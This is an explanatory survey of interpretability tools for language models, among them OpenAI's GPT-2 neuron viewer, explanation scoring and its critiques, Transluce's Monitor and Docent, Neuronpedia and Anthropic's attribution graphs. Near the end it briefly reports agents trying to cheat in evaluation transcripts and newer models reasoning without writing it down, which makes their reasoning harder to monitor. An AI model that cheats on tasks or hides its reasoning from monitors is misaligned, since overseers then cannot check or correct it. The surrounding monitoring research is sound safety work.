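Tenney and colleagues stated that most such methods do not causally predict a model's behaviour, and another of their examples illustrates this. A model set up a mathematics problem with the right numbers but calculated the wrong answer, and its heatmap was spread evenly over the earlier results. The developer suspected that calculation notes in the prompt were distracting the model and removed them. The new heatmap focused on the relevant numbers, but the answer was still wrong.

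## Adding written explanations and scores: OpenAI's GPT-2 neuron viewer

Ecco and LIT leave users to work out what a pattern of activations means. Nobody could do this by hand for a whole language model. GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, has 307,200 feed-forward neurons, with 6,400 in each of its 48 layers. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write a short description of every one. OpenAI released the descriptions in May 2023 with a website, the neuron viewer. Like Microscope and Neuroscope, it has a page for each neuron, but it also shows GPT-4's explanation and a score for how well that explanation predicts the neuron's activations.

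Some people who worked on the earlier tools also worked on this one. Nick Cammarata, who had led the study of curve detectors, had the idea of asking GPT-4 to explain neurons and built the viewer with William Saunders. Gabriel Goh, who had helped add CLIP to Microscope, suggested a sparse activation function for one of the experiments.

### A neuron's page

As on Neuroscope, a page shows passages of text with each token shaded by the neuron's activation. The data OpenAI released for each neuron includes the passages with the highest activations, which can mislead on their own, along with samples from several ranges of activation and a completely random sample.

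The viewer can show the activations GPT-4 predicted from the explanation alone next to the real ones. Users can compare the two to see where the explanation fails, which the score does not show. However, the results are all precomputed. In *New OpenAI Paper*, a forum discussion of the release, one reader wished for a way to play with the neurons and test ideas about what they mean.

The page also lists related neurons, which OpenAI found from the model's weights. Let *u* be a neuron's output vector, the one it adds to the token's running vector, and let *w* be the input weights of a neuron in a later layer. The later layer first rescales each component of the running vector by a fixed factor *g*. The strength of the connection is

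Σₖ *u*ₖ *g*ₖ *w*ₖ.

If *u* = (1, 2), *g* = (1, 0.5) and *w* = (3, −2), the strength is 3 − 2 = 1, so activating the earlier neuron tends to raise the later one's activation. This number covers only the direct path between the two neurons and omits anything the layers in between do with the earlier neuron's output. A strong connection also matters little if the earlier neuron is rarely active.

The same calculation links neurons to tokens. Replacing *u* with a token's embedding gives an estimate of how strongly the token itself would activate the neuron. Combining the neuron's output vector with the embeddings shows which tokens the neuron directly promotes as the next word, much as the logit lens decodes a running vector. The viewer therefore gives some evidence of how a neuron affects the output, which a list of top-activating passages cannot.

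According to a passage that Willison (2023) quotes, OpenAI created an overview of the model by converting each explanation into a vector that represents its meaning, clustering the vectors and asking GPT-4 to label each cluster. Neurons in the same cluster have similar explanations but may not behave similarly. If GPT-4 wrongly describes a neuron as responding to sports, the neuron ends up among the sports neurons.

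### Explain, simulate, score

To explain a neuron, OpenAI ran GPT-2 XL on 60,000 random passages of 64 tokens from its training data and found the five with the neuron's highest activations, as Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) describe in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*. GPT-4 received these passages as a list of tokens, each followed by its activation, and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.

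This format uses about four times as many tokens as the text alone and is hard for a person to read. Lee and colleagues instead tried showing the plain passage followed by a list of its most active tokens. When the weaker GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations, the average score on random neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4 the score hardly changed, from 0.121 to 0.124, so the format was probably not the main reason GPT-4's explanations scored poorly.

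To score an explanation, a second copy of GPT-4, called the simulator, reads the explanation and some new passages and predicts the neuron's activation on each token. The score is the correlation between the real activations *a* and the simulated ones *s*:

*r* = Σ (*a*ᵢ − *ā*)(*s*ᵢ − *s̄*) / √[Σ (*a*ᵢ − *ā*)² × Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)²],

where *ā* and *s̄* are the averages. A perfect prediction scores 1, and an unrelated one scores about 0.

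Suppose a neuron responds strongly to days of the week and weakly to kitchen equipment, but the explanation mentions only the days. On the tokens "see", "you", "Tuesday" and "oven", the real activations are (0, 0, 10, 2) and the simulated ones are (0, 0, 8, 0). The averages are 3 and 2, so the differences from the average are (−3, −3, 7, −1) and (−2, −2, 6, −2). The top of the formula is 6 + 6 + 42 + 2 = 56 and the bottom is √(68 × 48) ≈ 57.1, so the score is about 0.98.

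Missing the weaker meaning therefore barely lowers the score. If the neuron were as active on "oven" as on "Tuesday", the same prediction would score only 0.58. Predicting 8 instead of 10 for "Tuesday" doesn't lower the score by itself, because correlation ignores overall scale.

The score also depends on which passages are given to the simulator. Most neurons are rarely active, so a small random sample may contain hardly any activations to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also scored explanations on a mixture of top-activating and random passages, as Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability*. However, this mixture favours explanations that cover only the neuron's strongest responses.

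A low score can come from a poor simulator as well as a poor explanation. Larger simulators were better, but still worse than people at the same task. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) points out that every score based on a language model's judgement has this limitation. A high-scoring explanation might also help GPT-4 predict activations without making sense to a person. Bills and colleagues checked this and found that people preferred the higher-scoring explanations.

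### Scoring by effect on the output

Predicting a neuron's activations is not the same as reproducing its effect on the model. Bills and colleagues therefore developed a second measure, ablation scoring, which replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones while GPT-2 runs. It then measures how much GPT-2's next-token probabilities change. Let *D*(simulated) be the average change, and let *D*(mean) be the change when the neuron is fixed at its average activation instead. The score is

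1 − *D*(simulated) / *D*(mean).

If the simulated activations change the output by 0.02 and the average activation changes it by 0.10, the score is 0.8. An explanation scores 0 if it does no better than assuming the average activation. The researchers considered this scoring method the better standard, but it takes much more computation. They found correlation a reasonable substitute and used it for most of their results.

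Even a perfect ablation score would not show how the neuron affects GPT-2's output. If the simulator predicts every activation correctly, the output stays the same whether or not the explanation mentions the neuron's effect. OpenAI's example was a neuron that activates on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help count sentences, and "full stops" would be an accurate explanation in both cases.

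### What the scores showed

OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons, less than 1% of the total, had explanations scoring at least 0.8. The vast majority of explanations scored poorly, and GPT-4's were worse than those written by people. OpenAI also acknowledged that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. Lee and colleagues found that the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons were mostly in the early layers.

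The more interesting neurons often depended on context. To find them, Dan Mossing compared the explanations with a table of each neuron's average activation on every token. If a neuron only detects particular words, such a table can predict its activations well. The neurons that the table predicted badly included some that respond to similes. Leo Gao, also on the team, found a "don't stop" neuron and was the first to notice that GPT-4's explanations tended to be too broad. For example, if a neuron activates on "stop" only after "don't", the explanation "the word 'stop'" would still score well on passages where "stop" rarely appears in other contexts.

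Scores rose when GPT-4 thought of possible counterexamples to its explanation, saw how the neuron responded to them, and revised the explanation. Larger explainer models also raised scores, but slowly. Among GPT-2-style models, scores fell steeply as the model being explained grew. This was a poor sign for a method that OpenAI hoped would eventually help detect safety problems in its largest models.

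Bills and colleagues also tried explaining other directions in activation space instead of individual neurons, since a neuron with several meanings may have no good short explanation. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 explain it and simulate its activations, then adjusted the direction to increase its correlation with the simulation. Repeating this in layer 10 produced directions with an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Some of this gain is expected because the procedure optimizes the score, but the experiment showed that a layer can contain directions that are much easier to describe than its neurons.

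OpenAI also noted that some neurons may represent concepts people have no words for, which was one of the Distill team's reasons for using pictures. It added that the explanations describe correlations in ordinary text without the mechanism behind them, so even high-scoring ones could fail on unusual text. According to SourcePulse's *automated-interpretability by openai*, OpenAI later found a bug in its code for GPT-2's activation function that had made the recorded activations slightly wrong.

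### Testing the best explanations

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested whether even the highest-scoring explanations were reliable. They chose 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 they counted in the released data with explanation scores of at least 0.8. For each explanation, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it, and the researchers put these into sentences to see whether the neuron activated. They also searched a large body of text for phrases that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether those phrases fit the explanation.

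The neuron activated on 64% of the phrases that matched its explanation, and only 50% of the phrases that activated it matched the explanation. These figures give an F1 score of 0.56, compared with 0 for explanations paired with random neurons. One neuron described as responding to days of the week activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

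Huang and colleagues explained how such an explanation can score highly. For example, a neuron might respond only to "2000" but have the explanation "the years 2000 and 2001". The published score used five top-activating passages and five random ones. The top passages all contain "2000", and "2001" is unlikely to appear in the random ones, so the simulator is unlikely to lower the score by wrongly predicting a response to "2001". Testing the neuron on new sentences written from the explanation exposes the error.

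Their test is also biased because it counts any activation above zero. In the earlier example, "oven", with an activation of 2, would count as much as "Tuesday", with an activation of 10. An explanation that mentions only days would account for one of the two activating words, or 50%, although its correlation score is 0.98. The test may give weak activations too much weight for someone who wants only the main meaning, while correlation gives them too little for a complete description. Neither bias accounts for the neuron that doesn't activate on "Thursday".

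The team also found a correlation of −0.1 between GPT-4's score and the F1 score. This evidence is limited because they had selected only neurons with GPT-4 scores between 0.8 and 1, which leaves little variation to compare. Still, it suggests that users should not trust an explanation with a score of 0.95 much more than one with 0.85.

A second experiment tested whether the explanations identify neurons that the model uses. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model should answer 2024. If a neuron carries the year, giving it the value it had in "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. Huang and colleagues ran tests of this kind for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations. They chose which groups of neurons to change using GPT-4's explanations and scores, at random, or by how much more active the neurons were on the relevant words than on others.

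Neurons chosen by explanation did about as well as random ones on most tasks. Only those for numbers did better than random, and they still did far worse than neurons chosen by activation. The test is strict, and many explanations could be correct even if their neurons did badly on it, since a neuron could detect that a year is present without encoding which year. But neurons chosen by activation did much better on the same test, so the result is a serious problem for anyone using the explanations to decide which neurons to edit. The researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron had the expected effect. According to InfoQ (2024), OpenAI's later Transformer Debugger, which includes an expanded neuron viewer, lets users switch off individual neurons and see what changes.

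Huang and colleagues also criticized the wording of the explanations. More than 30% contained the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might or might not include pasta. Others named a general category and then a "specific" one, so a reader could not tell whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" included question marks. The team suggested that a programming language might be better for writing explanations. A smaller remedy is to change the prompt. Neuronpedia still offers a version of OpenAI's method, but since May 2025 it has instructed the model to leave out phrases such as "phrases related to". The prompt also includes the tokens that the neuron most strongly promotes, so the explanation can take the neuron's output into account.

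### Later ways of scoring

Some later methods test an explanation on text written for the purpose, as Huang and colleagues did. In SASC, which Atkinson and Feucht describe, a language model writes passages that fit the explanation, and the score measures how much more strongly the unit activates on them than on unrelated text. This can reveal an explanation that is too broad, but it cannot find a second meaning the explanation leaves out. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), Oikarinen and Weng addressed that omission by trying to explain a neuron's whole range of activations instead of only the highest. They also extended simulation scoring to image networks.

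*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced two methods for scoring explanations of sparse autoencoder features. Both replace the prediction of exact activations with a simpler question. In detection, a language model reads an explanation and a passage and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the model decides whether they fit the explanation. Both methods include passages in which the feature is inactive, so a model that always answers yes does no better than chance.

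These scores can also be misleading if the test items give away the answer. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing results stored on Neuronpedia for 500 features of GPT-2 small. Most of the active passages were cropped to put the strongest activation in the middle. A rule that ignored the explanation and answered yes whenever the middle token was marked had an accuracy of 0.979, averaged over active and inactive passages. The language models that had read the explanations averaged 0.838. Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the code. In the few passages where the rule was wrong, Chen found no sign that the language models were using the same shortcut.

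Chen found a related weakness in OpenAI's original scores. Suppose the simulator in the "Tuesday" and "oven" example also reads a second passage of four tokens, on which the neuron is inactive. Predicting 1 for every token in the first passage and 0 for every token in the second gives a correlation of about 0.46, even though it doesn't identify which words activate the neuron. A similar rule, which predicted activity throughout the five top passages, averaged 0.227 on 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, while GPT-4's simulations averaged 0.160. GPT-4 was not told which passages were the top ones, so it could not have used this rule. The comparison shows that a low positive score is only weak evidence that an explanation identifies the right words.

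The explanations were still informative. When Chen had a newer commercial model, Jev, simulate the neurons, its simulations scored 0.197 with the correct explanations and 0.017 with explanations shuffled between neurons. Chen recommends publishing every score next to the best score that a rule can achieve without using the explanation.

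## Design ideas that current observability interfaces kept

OpenAI's GPT-2 viewer showed only stored results. Observability interfaces instead run the model on the user's own input and show what is active inside it. The main ones in 2026 are Monitor from the nonprofit lab Transluce, the public website Neuronpedia, and the attribution graph viewer that Anthropic published in 2025. All three contain ideas also found in the older tools. Similar displays don't establish that one team learned from another, since both may have solved the same problem independently. Shared authors, citations and reused code are better evidence.

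### A session in Monitor

Transluce released Monitor in October 2024 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta language model with 458,752 feed-forward neurons. Every neuron already had a description written by an 8-billion-parameter model, which Choi, Huang and colleagues had trained for the purpose in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024). On automated measures, the descriptions were about as good as a human expert's.

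In the best-known example of Transluce's Monitor, the user asks which is bigger, 9.8 or 9.11, and the model answers 9.11. Monitor then lists neurons with their descriptions, and the user can rank them by activation or by attribution. Neurons differ in scale, so the activation ranking compares each activation with that neuron's own extreme values. A neuron with an activation of 4 and an extreme of 5 ranks above one with an activation of 6 and an extreme of 20. For the attribution ranking, the user selects a token in the answer, and Monitor uses gradients to estimate which neurons made it more likely.

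The list is still long, so a language model reads the descriptions, groups related neurons and flags any groups that seem out of place. In this case, the groups included the September 11 attacks and Bible verses. Both suggest an explanation, because 9.11 comes after 9.8 when the numbers are read as dates or verses.

The user tests this by steering, which means changing activations while the model runs. Monitor sets the neurons in those groups to zero and generates the answer again, and the new answer is that 9.8 is bigger. The user can also type a concept, and Monitor finds neurons with matching descriptions to strengthen or suppress.

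In a December 2024 talk, *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, Steinhardt presented Monitor as a way to understand several puzzling behaviours of this kind. One corrected answer is fairly weak evidence, since the model may have been close to the right answer before the edit. A better test is to repeat the edit on many pairs of numbers and compare the results with switching off the same number of unrelated neurons. Another user followed the same steps when the model counted no r's in "berry". The suspicious groups of neurons concerned currency and Indian cities, perhaps because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees, and suppressing them produced the correct answer, two.

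### A page for every unit

Neuronpedia began as a game in which players wrote explanations of neurons and tried to beat GPT-4's scores. According to Neuronpedia, the site collected over 10,000 explanations, and half scored higher than GPT-4's. But the game addressed only one narrow research question, so in early 2024 the developers ended it and turned the site into a platform for researchers. By then, many of them were studying sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons.

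A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained on a model's activation vectors. It represents each vector *x* as a sum of directions *d*ᵢ, each multiplied by a feature activation *f*ᵢ that is zero or positive. Leaving out some details, training minimizes

‖*x* − Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ.

The first term penalizes errors in the reconstruction, and the second favours using few features. Suppose two neurons both have an activation of 3, so *x* = (3, 3), and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The first two directions together reproduce *x* with an activation of 3 each, for a penalty of 6λ. The third reproduces it alone with an activation of about 4.2, for a penalty of about 4.2λ. Training therefore favours the third, and the user sees one active feature instead of two active neurons.

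Each feature on Neuronpedia has a page with the passages that activate it most, the tokens it promotes and a chart of how often it is active. As on Microscope, every page has its own link. The link has to identify the autoencoder as well as the model and layer, because two autoencoders trained on the same layer find different features. Researchers can also collect pages in lists and embed them in their own articles. The biggest change from Microscope is that readers can test a feature on their own text.

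Live testing matters because the stored examples can come from a small sample. The page for one feature of Pythia-70M, a small open model, draws on 32,768 passages of 128 tokens each, or about 4.2 million tokens in total, while the earlier Neuroscope used up to 9 billion.

The layout of these pages has a documented source. Johnny Lin, the site's founder, mentioned adding the "Anthropic dashboard" for another researcher's GPT-2 small features when uploading them. The resemblance to Microscope is weaker evidence of influence, since giving each item its own address is an obvious choice for any website.

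Neuronpedia now covers more than features. As of 2026, its *Introduction* lists pages for 8.6 million feed-forward neurons in 10 models and over 36,000 attention heads in 37 models. Users can search more than 50 million features and other directions, either by the meaning of their explanations or by running a text through a model to find which ones it activates. LSTMVis had already offered the second kind of search for a single network.

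### Tracing an answer back to the prompt

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* let users click from a channel to the channels that had contributed to it, which showed how one unit affects another in a way that a ranked list does not. The attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) do something similar for language models. In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path leads to features for saying that word's first letter in the right position, and these lead to "DAG".

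To make such a graph, the researchers first replace the model's feed-forward layers with a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder predicts a feed-forward layer's output from its input, so its features stand in for the layer's computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder reproduces the vector it reads. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads the running vector at one layer and can contribute to the output of that feed-forward layer and all later ones.

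For each prompt, they add back whatever the transcoder got wrong and fix the attention weights at the values the model computed. The result then gives exactly the model's output on that prompt. It also makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. If a source feature *s* has activation *a*ₛ, its contribution to a target feature *t* is

*A* = *a*ₛ × *w*,

where *w* is the rate at which the target's input rises with the source's activation. A source with an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1.5. Another with an activation of 2 and a weight of −0.25 contributes −0.5. If these are the only sources, the target's input is exactly 1.0, and the target is active if that exceeds its threshold.

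This is again activation times gradient, but the contributions now add up exactly, whereas in the Distill interfaces the product was an approximation. The replacement itself is now the approximate part. Without the corrections, the largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model predicts the same next token as the model on only 50% of test prompts. The researchers had left out prompts on which the model was very confident, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text.

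The link to Distill is partly documented. Chris Olah and Shan Carter worked on both the 2018 Distill article and *Circuit Tracing*. But Ameisen and colleagues credit the core logic of the graphs to Dunefsky and colleagues, whose work, more recent than the Distill article, had already used transcoders to trace single prompts.

The LM Transparency Tool, which Tufanov and colleagues at Meta released in 2024, also traces a prediction back through a language model. It starts from the predicted token and keeps only connections whose contribution exceeds a threshold set by the user. The user can then open a connection to see individual attention heads or neurons and the tokens they promote. The tool analyzes the model's own components, so it doesn't need a replacement model, but a whole head or feed-forward block may do many unrelated things.

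Fixing the attention weights seriously limits a graph, which then shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. In the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph links the earlier "Sally" directly to the prediction and leaves out the interesting step, in which the model searched for what had followed "Aunt" before. On a multiple-choice question, the graph shows that the model answered "B" but not how it identified the correct option. BertViz has the opposite limitation, because it displays the attention weights but not what information moved. Neuronpedia has since added graphs from Fudan University's OpenMOSS team that include attention.

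### Grouping units by their role

A short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections, so a program removes the parts that contribute least to the output. The smaller graph typically has a tenth as many nodes and accounts for 20% less of the model's behaviour. It often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

The older tools used matrix factorization to reduce the number of units. In Anthropic's viewer, the researcher does this by hand, grouping nodes into "supernodes". Three features in the "DAG" example respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for this prompt, so the researchers treat the three features as one. A different grouping might make more sense for a text about digital cameras.

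Matrix factorization can only find units that are active together, and it can't identify which of their shared properties matters. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features automatically, both by the directions they write and by their connections in the graph, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. But grouping by hand takes a lot of work, and two researchers may group the same nodes differently. Anyone who already has a theory could choose groups that make it look simpler than it is.

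Language models have begun to take over this work. In *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs*, automatically generated supernodes were as interpretable as human-made ones on automated measures. The test prompts asked about capitals and required an intermediate step, such as identifying Texas as the state that contains Dallas, and the program recovered a supernode for that step in 97 of 100 prompts. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew in advance what the step should be, and most real prompts have no known answer to check against. As a first attempt at open-ended use, the program also annotated 200 graphs from Wikipedia prompts, and a language model selected the ones worth a person's time.

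Unlike the groups in the Distill interfaces and Ecco, a feature keeps its number and page across prompts, but it may be too narrow to describe what different prompts have in common. When Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", no feature was active on all twelve. Features also became more specific as the transcoder grew, so users of a larger, more accurate transcoder may have more features to group.

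### Testing by changing something

LIT let users edit the input, but most of the older interfaces offered no way to change an activation. The idea of changing activations developed separately. In *GAN Dissection* (2018), Bau, Zhu and colleagues examined networks that generate pictures. They matched each unit to a type of object by comparing where the unit was active with where a second program found that object in the picture. When they switched off a network's tree units, it drew churches with few or no trees. When they forced door units on at a chosen spot, a door appeared if the spot was on a building but usually not if it was in the sky. A public demonstration let people paint with the units. Hendrik Strobelt, who had built LSTMVis, co-wrote the paper.

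LM-Debugger, by Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), brought such edits to GPT-2. For each layer, it shows the model's top tokens before and after the feed-forward sublayer, and the neurons that contributed most. It describes each neuron by the tokens its output vector promotes. The user can switch a neuron on or off and see how the prediction changes. Monitor works similarly, but uses written descriptions instead of lists of tokens.

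*GAN Dissection* and Monitor have a personal connection through Sarah Schwettmann, one of Transluce's founders, who had worked with David Bau on a system that wrote descriptions of neurons in image networks. Monitor's similarity to LM-Debugger may be coincidental.

Researchers test an attribution graph's predictions by changing features in the model. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95 to "36+59", and its graph shows one path that works out the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. When the researchers reversed the activations of the features for a number ending in 6, they disrupted the last-digit path but left the others mostly intact. The model then answered 98, which has the correct tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, reversing the features for 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91, so the researchers advised against reading too much into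 the exact digits.

They acknowledged that such tests are coarse. They usually changed several features at once, tried different ranges of layers and reported the range with the largest effect. In a more systematic check, the replacement predicted effects reasonably well a few layers after a change but much worse many layers later. The graphs are therefore more reliable for showing that two groups of features are connected than for predicting the size of an effect.

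Users can now run these tests themselves. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library that makes attribution graphs for open models, with a viewer hosted by Neuronpedia. Participants in an Anthropic fellowship programme released the library in May 2025. This is the clearest case of reuse, since Ameisen and colleagues had shared the code for their interface. A user types a prompt, waits a few seconds for a graph and can share it with a link. Neuronpedia later added steering to the graph page, which lets users pin and group nodes, then suppress a whole group to see whether the answer changes as expected.

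### Labels and scores

The written descriptions of 2023 are now standard, but the scores that accompanied them are not. On Neuronpedia, the Pythia-70M feature mentioned above has the explanation "the action of understanding or explaining meanings". GPT-4o mini wrote it using a format borrowed from OpenAI that pairs tokens with activations. The page shows "No Scores" for this explanation. A reader can generate another explanation with a newer model or test the feature on a sentence. A quick test may be more informative than a score, given the scores' weaknesses, but a reader who does neither has no warning that the explanation might be wrong.

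Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human ones more reliable. Human labels can also be wrong. For addition problems with pairs of two-digit numbers, the researchers could plot a feature's response to every possible input, and the plots revealed numerous errors in labels they had based only on top-activating text. They had labelled one feature as detecting sums that end in 5, when it detected a number ending in 6 added to one ending in 9. The mistaken label described what usually followed in the text. The team worried that labels for vaguer ideas, such as different kinds of refusal, could be much worse.

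A label can also omit a unit's effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap found this with the neuron that promotes "John" for both a password-cracking program and a Gospel author. Choi and colleagues' description of when the neuron activates does not mention John. Cammarata similarly reports that a neuron for the Titanic seemed to have unrelated uses, but in many of these the next word was "boat". The tool had not shown this because it analyzed only the preceding text.

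*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest recent tests of neuron descriptions. The researchers, at the interpretability company Goodfire, had AI agents run experiments on neurons in an open Qwen model and write descriptions of them. Given a description, another model could tell whether the neuron would activate in a passage with 95% accuracy. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the alternatives were random passages, which rarely resemble the right one. In a second test, a model used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A description of something that merely occurs alongside the real cause of a neuron's activation would probably fail that test.

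They also replaced neurons' strong activations with simulated ones, much as OpenAI had in its ablation scoring. This undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neurons. Weak activations were harder to predict, but they affected the model less.

Natural language autoencoders, an Anthropic method available on Neuronpedia since 2026, translate a model's activations directly into English instead of displaying individual units. The user has less to read, but there is no fixed unit whose description they could check on other inputs.

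### Neurons or features

What these tools display has changed more than their design. Anthropic's 2023 conclusion that neurons were unsuitable units of analysis had strong support at the time. In the small model Anthropic studied, raters gave the median neuron 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning they couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In OpenAI's GPT-2 project, only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable even by the most generous measure, according to Cammarata.

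Cammarata now estimates that in Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neurons have one main job when positive and negative activations are counted separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. These figures are preliminary and depend on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" during training later came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself" as well. Cammarata sees this as one idea that extended to related ones, though someone who reads only the final examples might see two unrelated meanings.

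The comparison with 2023 combines several changes, because the models are different, the tools are better, and researchers now judge a neuron partly by its effects. Shone and Dunlap's results suggest that the last change matters a lot. They also tested two other reasons for abandoning neurons: representations seem to change between layers, and facts seem to be spread over many neurons. They found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning in most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented related concepts, so a person could still interpret them.

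Features have practical disadvantages too, because someone has to train the network that finds them and that network is imperfect. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a cross-layer transcoder would take about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end graphics processor, for a model with 2 billion parameters and about 3,800 hours for one with 9 billion. Whatever the transcoder fails to reconstruct appears in the graph as error nodes, which nobody can interpret. When the researchers gave a model a request for malware written in scrambled capital letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, and they could not trace why the model refused.

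They expected graphs of ordinary neurons to produce interesting results too. Arora and colleagues have since built a system that traces circuits through neurons, and found that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features. Some of the same people created AxBench, a 2025 comparison in which even simple methods steered models better than sparse autoencoders did. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples.

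A person reading a model's neurons has more to read than one reading its features. Tigges and colleagues removed 92.2% of the activations in their model's specialized feed-forward blocks, and its loss, a measure of prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. That still left 320 neurons in every layer for each token. In *Circuit Tracing*, about a hundred features are active for each token across the whole model. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because the features reproduce the model less accurately. Results from one model may also not hold for others. inneratom-ai found that, with the same limit on the rise in loss, the smallest Gemma 3 model needs 37.9% of its neurons and the largest needs 21.5%.

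It is also unclear how far the results apply to the strongest commercial models, whose designs are secret. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) raised this doubt but thought at least some of the work would transfer.

The two camps overlap. Three of the five researchers who wrote Goodfire's paper on neurons, Curt Tigges, Tom McGrath and Owen Lewis, had earlier worked with Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues on a circuits project involving several organizations. Goodfire had also built a desktop interface for steering Llama 3 with sparse autoencoder features. For now, Neuronpedia hosts both neurons and features, and Goodfire has published an atlas of neurons. If the results for neurons hold up, a tool could offer neurons for any open model as soon as the model is released, and add features once someone has trained them.

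### Reading what agents wrote

An AI agent carries out long tasks with tools, and a single run can produce a transcript of hundreds of pages. An evaluation may include thousands of runs. Displaying the active neurons for every token would add even more to read. In 2025 the team behind Monitor released Docent, which analyses the transcripts instead. The user asks a question, such as where an agent tried to cheat, and a language model reads the transcripts, points to relevant passages and groups similar answers. In the first version, the user could also edit a transcript at a chosen step and rerun the agent from there.

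Docent's workflow is similar to Monitor's, with passages in place of neurons. The similarity is not a coincidence, since the same people built both. Docent's mix of searching, editing and rerunning also resembles LIT, but the resemblance is the only evidence of a connection. Transluce has kept the code for Monitor and Docent public and was still updating Docent's in July 2026.

Transcripts are easier to read than activations, and the user can check every passage that Docent cites. However, the language model may miss a passage, and an agent may not write down why it acted, which is a growing problem. Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier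 model's.

Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its priorities partly for this reason. It used to aim mainly to understand fully how models work by breaking them down into interpretable parts. It now concentrates on research that can help with safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring activations for misaligned intentions that a model does not express, and finding out why a model misbehaved. An investigator might use a tool like Docent to find the step at which an agent went wrong, then look at the activations at that step for a reason the agent never wrote down.

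## Design ideas that were dropped, and the state of the old tools

The condition of the old tools in 2026 is only indirect evidence about the ideas behind them, because whether a tool still works can depend on whether anyone maintains its code, however strong or weak its design.

### Libraries

BertViz still gets occasional updates. Jesse Vig published version 1.4.0 in April 2022. In April 2025, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed the last code change as August 2023. The code has changed again since then, most recently on 8 January 2026. The current release is 1.4.1. The attention-head and model views need only attention weights in a standard format, so they can display models much newer than BertViz. The neuron view still covers only BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa.

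LIT supports the newest models of the group. PAIR added Gemini, Gemma, Llama and Mistral to its prompt-debugging panels and removed obsolete demonstrations. Google released the latest package, *lit-nlp 1.3.1*, on 20 December 2024. It requires a version of NumPy, a basic numerical library, older than 2.0. PAIR's *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)* says that a small team is actively developing LIT, but the 2024 package contains the same sentence, so it does not show that anyone was working on LIT in 2026. The project's website was online in January 2026, but it is unconfirmed whether its hosted demonstrations still run.

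Ecco's last release, a quick fix, came out on 9 January 2022. Half of its 18 releases came in November 2020. RepositoryStats listed 33 unresolved issues by February 2025 and 31 changes to the code since the start of 2022, so Alammar or other contributors kept working on it for a while without publishing a new version. SourcePulse's *ecco by jalammar* lists support for GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and T0, and users can add their own models. The documentation was still online in July 2026, but it is unclear whether Ecco works with current versions of the libraries it depends on.

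Lucid, which made the pictures for the Distill articles and Microscope, is no longer under development. Its code last changed on 6 February 2023, and Ecosyste.ms lists it as archived, which on GitHub means read-only. Volunteers had maintained it and, according to the project description on SourceForge, could not offer much technical support. Lucid never supported version 2 of TensorFlow, the Google framework it was written for.

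Other developers have rebuilt Lucid at least three times. *Lucent* adapts it to PyTorch, the framework that many researchers now use, and *Luna* provides feature visualization for TensorFlow 2. *Sparks of Explainability* describes a third library, Xplique, which builds on Lucid and includes both the 2017 method and newer ones. So researchers can still make the pictures, although the original notebooks may need old software.

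### Websites

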